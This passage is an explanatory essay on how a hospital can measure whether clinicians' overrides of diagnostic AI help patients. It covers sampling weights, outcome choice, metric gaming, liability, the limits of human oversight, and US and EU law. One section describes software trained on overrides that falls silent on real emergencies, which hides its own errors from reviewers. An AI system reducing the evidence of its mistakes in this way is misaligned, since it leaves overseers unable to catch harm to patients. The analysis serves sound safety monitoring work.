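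## Running the measure in a health system

Few hospitals will run a trial of overrides, and software and staff will keep changing after any trial ends, so hospitals need a routine they can repeat every month. An invented hospital, East, shows how one could work. East's software checks emergency scans and X-rays for a dozen findings, from brain bleeds to broken fingers. The radiologist saves a draft report, sees the software's result and then signs a final version, so she has seen every result she overrides.

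### One month at East

East logs every recommendation along with the draft, the final report and the software version. In one month it logs 10,000 recommendations, one per patient, and radiologists override 600 of them.

East reviews all 120 overrides in which a radiologist dismissed a flag for something that can kill within days, such as a bleed or a lung clot. It also reviews a random fifth of the other 480 overrides and a random 400 of the 9,400 recommendations that radiologists followed. Two reviewers read each case without knowing which answer came from the software. East sorts the cases by what the software flagged, before anyone knows how the patients fared. If staff added cases later because a patient had died, the sample would exaggerate the harm.

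| | Cases | Reviewed | Weight | Reviewers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous flags dismissed** | 120 | 120 | 1 | AI right 30, radiologist right 84, unsettled 6 |
| **Other overrides** | 480 | 96 | 5 | AI right 12, radiologist right 80, unsettled 4 |
| **Recommendations followed** | 9,400 | 400 | 23.5 | Both right 396, both wrong 4 |

The reviewers read every dangerous dismissal but only a fifth of the other overrides, so each reviewed case is weighted by the number of cases it represents, 1 for a dangerous dismissal and 5 for any other override. East therefore estimates that 30 × 1 + 12 × 5 = 90 of its 600 overrides, or 15%, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Without the weights, the estimate would be 42 out of 216, or 19%, because dangerous dismissals are overrepresented among the reviewed cases.

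Only the sampled overrides add sampling error. If N is the number of cases in that group, n the number reviewed and p the share in which the AI was right, then

**standard error = N × √[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)].**

With N = 480, n = 96 and p = 0.125, the standard error is 14.6. The 95% confidence interval is 61 to 119 wrong overrides, or 10% to 20% of the total. The interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes or the unsettled cases. If the AI was right in every unsettled case, the estimated number of wrong overrides rises from 90 to 116.

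Radiologists corrected the software about 484 times, and their overrides did more good than harm if all errors count equally. But when they dismissed its alerts, they spared 84 patients a false alarm and missed 30 real emergencies, so those dismissals did net harm if a missed emergency is more than 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

The four shared errors scale up to about 94 for the whole month, slightly more than the number of wrong overrides. Because four is a small count, the exact 95% interval is wide, from about 26 to 240. Two more months with the same results would bring the total to 12 errors in 1,200 reviews and narrow the interval to roughly 50 to 160 a month. East also needs its second reviewer here, because a lone reviewer who wrongly found an error in 1% of sound cases would report about four shared errors even if there were none.

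Reviewing the month's 616 cases takes about 103 hours, with two reviewers each spending five minutes per case. The agreed cases take up two thirds of that time. East can't estimate shared errors without them, although they are the obvious cases to cut when money is short.

### Breaking the result down

Suppose East's vendor updated the software in the middle of the month.

| | Dangerous flags dismissed | AI right |
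|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| **New version** | 70 | 25 (36%) |

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may detect smaller bleeds, which the radiologists still mistake for artefacts. East could show them examples within days. The monthly average of 25% would have hidden the problem.

East should also report its results by direction of override, patient group and clinician group, but one at a time. Combining two directions, four patient groups, three clinician groups and two versions would make 48 subgroups, with an average of only 2.5 dangerous dismissals in each if all of them applied. For patient groups, East should report reviewers' verdicts as well as override rates.

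### Choosing outcomes

Reviewers can judge whether the clinician or the AI was right, but they can't tell whether a mistake hurt anyone. To find that out, East has to link overrides to patient outcomes it chose beforehand. If it tested six unrelated outcomes and reported whichever looked worst, it would have about a 26% chance of finding a "significant" effect where none existed.

| Outcome | Best use | When it arrives | How much an override could explain |
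|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to treatment** | Sepsis, stroke and clot alerts | Hours | Much of it, if the clock starts at the alert; faster treatment helps only patients who have the disease |
| **Adverse drug events** | Prescribing alerts | Hours to weeks | Much of it, if the injury is the one the alert warned about; harm from withholding the drug needs a separate count |
| **Unplanned return** | Emergency and primary care | Days to a month | A little, because patients return for many reasons |
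| **Unnecessary procedures** | Overrides that add a diagnosis or a test | Days to months | Much of it, but procedures that a dismissal prevented leave no trace |
| **Missed diagnosis at follow-up** | Dismissed flags | Days for a bleed, two to three years in breast screening | Much of it, if the AI marked the right spot and the disease was already visible |
| **Death** | Sepsis, clots and intensive care | Days to a year | Usually very little |

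Each of these ratings is a rough judgement about a single override. Comparisons between patients whose clinicians followed the AI's recommendation and patients whose clinicians overrode it are still confounded by severity, whichever outcome the hospital picks.

Dismissals can cause serious harm without visibly changing the number of deaths. Suppose 200 of East's 10,000 patients (2%) die within 30 days. Chance alone moves that monthly total by about 27 either way. If each of the 30 missed emergencies raised the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, the dismissals would cause six deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. East should therefore look first at missed diagnoses and delays in treatment, and read the charts of any patients who died after a dismissal.

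Hospital records miss some outcomes. Singh and colleagues point out that patients get care elsewhere or change insurers, and that records capture admissions and deaths better than slow decline. For chronic disease, they suggest measures such as blood pressure after 30 days and admissions within 90 days, which can be measured before most deaths occur. A hospital should report how many patients it lost track of, with separate counts for overridden and followed recommendations.

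### What hospitals do now

Existing safety programmes contain many of these parts but rarely measure overrides. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health-policy institute, recommends that a hospital set safety thresholds before it switches an AI tool on, name the people who will act when the tool crosses one, and plan how care will continue if they have to turn it off. At East, a threshold might be a 20% share of dangerous dismissals in which the AI was right. The month's 25% would then have triggered a review.

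Duke's hospitals are adding an AI flag to their ordinary incident reports. When a report carries the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the investigation. Dashboards then show the number of events by severity, tool and location. Joyce and colleagues include near misses in their list of metrics, but not overrides.

Many overrides are near misses. A radiologist who dismisses a false alarm that would have led to a risky treatment has stopped a mistake before it reached the patient. East's radiologists corrected the software about 484 times in a month, and few of them would have filled in an incident form each time. An override log can record such events without relying on anyone to report them.

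MedStar Health, another American system, also lets staff report AI problems through its incident system. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human-factors centre, calls this "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI contributed to a problem. MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools instead. A test can include errors that clinicians would not notice on the ward, so it measures something different from override logs.

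A hospital can also monitor the software directly. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that checks the output of software that detects brain bleeds. Five smaller models analyze the same scan, and the share that agree with the main software becomes a confidence score. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, low-confidence warnings improved accuracy enough to justify the false alarms when the main software reported a bleed. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

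East could use such a score to choose which agreed cases to review, reading more of those with low confidence and adjusting the weights to match. It would still need to review some high-confidence cases, because the software, the monitor and the radiologist could all make the same mistake on a difficult scan. Fang and colleagues found that their monitor tended to fail on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with very faint bleeds.

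*AI Monitoring*, from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), gives an example of why a hospital should track false alarms alongside overrides. A model for predicting heart-failure readmissions passed the usual accuracy test, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were never readmitted, so clinicians who ignored those flags were usually right. IHI treats acting on recommendations as a sign of healthy adoption, so a hospital that followed its advice without checking the flags could mistake good judgement for resistance to the AI. IHI also acknowledges that most hospitals lack the staff to link AI output to patients' outcomes comprehensively, and that most still rely on manual audits.

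### How the measure goes wrong

A falling override rate is easy to produce. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that their method cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29% in 6,689 heart and circulation cases. The cases came from records of patients admitted between 2001 and 2012, and a language model proposed a diagnosis for each. A formula scored each diagnosis and counted an "override" when the score fell below a threshold, so no clinician overrode any of them. The rate fell after the researchers adjusted the thresholds and other settings.

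The score combined the model's confidence in its own answer, the answer's similarity to the diagnosis in the record, and its length. When the model also rated its explanation as highly transparent, the formula was

**score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length,**

and the threshold was 0.55. An answer with a confidence of 0.95, a similarity of only 0.1 and the preferred length would score 0.475 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.705. The formula would accept it even though it barely resembled the patient's recorded diagnosis. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their results with real physicians' overrides, but their paper already interprets the fall as better alignment with clinicians. A hospital could fool itself in the same way by hiding the alerts that clinicians most often reject, or by counting an ignored alert as accepted.

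#### Liability

Clinicians also have reasons to avoid creating a record of an override. In a 2026 mock-jury experiment, 282 people considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% found against the radiologist when the scan had been read once, and 53% when it had been read twice. If the two groups were of similar size, chance could account for about 11 points of the 22-point gap, but not all of it.

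East's routine, with a draft before the AI's result and a final report after it, might therefore give radiologists some protection. But it also gives them a reason to record a second look they barely took. A hospital could help spot this by checking the time between the alert and the signature.

The experiment covers only overrides that go badly. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to face a jury, so fear of lawsuits may push clinicians to accept doubtful flags. But Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, reports that Medical Protection, a British body that defends doctors, has warned that doctors may face claims for following bad advice as well as for rejecting good advice.

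#### Paperwork

Recording an override often takes more work than accepting the AI's recommendation. *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in the *BMJ* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), gives the example of a doctor who sees a harmless thyroid cyst on ultrasound while an AI flags it as probable cancer. Sending the patient for a needless biopsy is easier than overriding the flag, which requires her to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If she overrides the flag and is wrong, she may also be liable for the delayed diagnosis.

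A busy doctor who has to give a reason for each override may choose the first one on the menu, or leave the alert unopened so that the log contains no override. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* advises clinicians to explain in their notes why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Asking doctors for a reason whether they accept or override the AI would at least remove the incentive to accept. East could do this for a random tenth of its radiologists' cases to keep the work manageable. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the response to one or two clicks, since even ten seconds per recommendation would be too much in a clinic that handles dozens an hour.

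#### Individual scorecards

Ranking clinicians would make these problems worse, and the ranks would mostly reflect luck, as with the lung-clot radiologists who saw only a few flags each. If East's 40 radiologists were equally good and each made three dangerous dismissals, each with a 25% chance of being wrong, about 17 would have a perfect record for the month and about six would be wrong at least twice. A radiologist who wanted to leave the bottom of the table could stop dismissing flags. The Kenyan clinics that ranked their staff by unresolved alerts similarly tempted them to clear alerts by editing the notes.

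East should therefore publish results for groups and show each clinician their own cases privately, for teaching. A clinician who repeatedly dismisses clear emergencies still needs attention, but a review of the scans is a better basis for that than a monthly percentage.

### Whether clinicians are a reliable safeguard

Monitoring overrides assumes that clinicians can catch the AI's mistakes, which Toro-Tobon calls a "fragile assumption". Regulators in the United States and Europe and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output, but clinicians already have little time or attention to spare and often cannot see how the software reached its answer. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on their review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

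HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who describe human oversight as more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. A legal expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compares relying on the physician to sending everyone off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Some experimental evidence supports these concerns. Ratwani told Healthcare Innovation that 75% of physicians in a simulation missed an error in AI-drafted replies to patients.

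East can test the assumption on its own patients. The software was wrong in about 578 cases, of which radiologists corrected 484, or about 84%. The other 94 were shared errors. Uncertainty about those shared errors alone means the true correction rate could be anywhere from 67% to 95%. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would calculate a rate of 100% every month, because it would see no shared errors.

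Even a catch rate of 67% would not justify removing the radiologists. If East had followed the software every time, it would have avoided about 90 wrong overrides but accepted 484 errors that its radiologists corrected. The *BMJ* critique is a strong argument against relying on clinicians as the only safeguard, but a weaker one for stopping them from overriding the AI, particularly where they can examine a patient and the AI cannot.

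Oversight also depends on conditions that a hospital controls. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four: clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene. A low catch rate on busy night shifts would suggest that clinicians lack time, which more training would do little to fix.

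According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price wants regulators to test how well medical AI performs with minimal oversight, partly so that places with few doctors can use it. Such tests would also help East, because a hospital should know before buying software if it is safe only when an alert expert checks every result.

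### Teaching the AI from overrides

A hospital with thousands of recorded overrides could use them to improve the software. Singh and colleagues propose treating each override as the clinician's preference for one action over another for a particular patient. Developers already train chatbots in a similar way, using people's preferences between two answers. The proposal has no results yet.

The main danger is that clinicians sometimes reject good advice because they lack the skill to carry it out. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override a sound recommendation to start a heart-failure drug for that reason. An AI that learned from the majority would stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with greater skill in the area:

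**weight = baseline + slope × capability.**

The result depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the 35 have a capability of 0.2, the other 15 have 0.9, and the slope is 1. In the table, each response is a weighted vote, which is simpler than the proposed training method.

| | Weight of the 35 who override | Weight of the 15 who accept | What the AI learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone counts equally** | 35 | 15 | To drop the recommendation |
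| **Baseline 0.5** | 24.5 | 21 | To drop the recommendation |
| **Baseline 0.1** | 10.5 | 15 | To keep it |

Capability is also hard to measure. The proposed system estimates it partly from how closely a clinician's choices match the current model's predictions, so clinicians who share the model's mistakes can look skilled. If the most experienced doctors share a bad habit, the weighting will spread it faster. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both problems and would check the trained model against patients' outcomes. That check would have to account for confounding by severity.

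Once the AI stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer override it, and the hospital loses the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Suppose East trains its software to stay silent on scans like the 120 whose dangerous flags radiologists dismissed. This would spare the radiologists 84 false alarms and lower the override rate from 6% to 4.8%, but the software would also miss the 30 real emergencies. Shared errors would rise from about 94 to 124. That increase is well within the uncertainty of the monthly sample, so East would probably notice only the drop in false alarms and overrides.

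Singh and colleagues advise watching for recommendations that the system has stopped making. East could keep the old version running without showing its output to clinicians, and review the cases that it flags and the new version does not. East could also train the system on reviewers' verdicts instead of raw overrides. This would provide fewer examples, but the system would not learn to treat a radiologist's decision as correct merely because she had the final say.

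### What the law requires

Neither American nor European law requires a hospital to find out whether overrides help patients. In the United States, the federal health department certifies electronic record software, and its 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers to supply background information on the AI tools in that software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), this information was due by 31 December 2024 and included the intended use, descriptions of the training and test data, and the dates of releases and revisions. The rule also required a way to collect and export users' feedback, including the action taken, for alerts based on fixed medical evidence, but not for predictive AI.

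The department has since withdrawn much of this in a new rule, HTI-5, which appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all the background-information requirements for decision support, along with the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The American Hospital Association had asked the department to keep the decision-support rules unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

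Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, medical-device rules and anti-discrimination law, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out. For a hospital like East, the contract now matters most. It should require the vendor to announce every update, label each result with a version number and provide the log in a form the hospital can analyse. A hospital that uses the feedback export for its older alerts should also confirm that the vendor will keep the export.

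*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that the European Union's AI Act requires hospitals to appoint qualified people to oversee each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or turn it off. The guide recommends structured procedures for overrides as good practice, not as a legal duty. The Act also requires logs that allow people to check a system's output afterwards, according to *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*.

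Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, including most diagnostic software. Until then, hospitals work under the older Medical Device Regulation, which does not specifically require human oversight, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*.

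Once the Act's duties apply, hospitals will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which is long enough to study most drug injuries and unplanned returns. A breast-screening programme that deleted its logs after six months would lose them long before it learned which women with dismissed flags had cancer.
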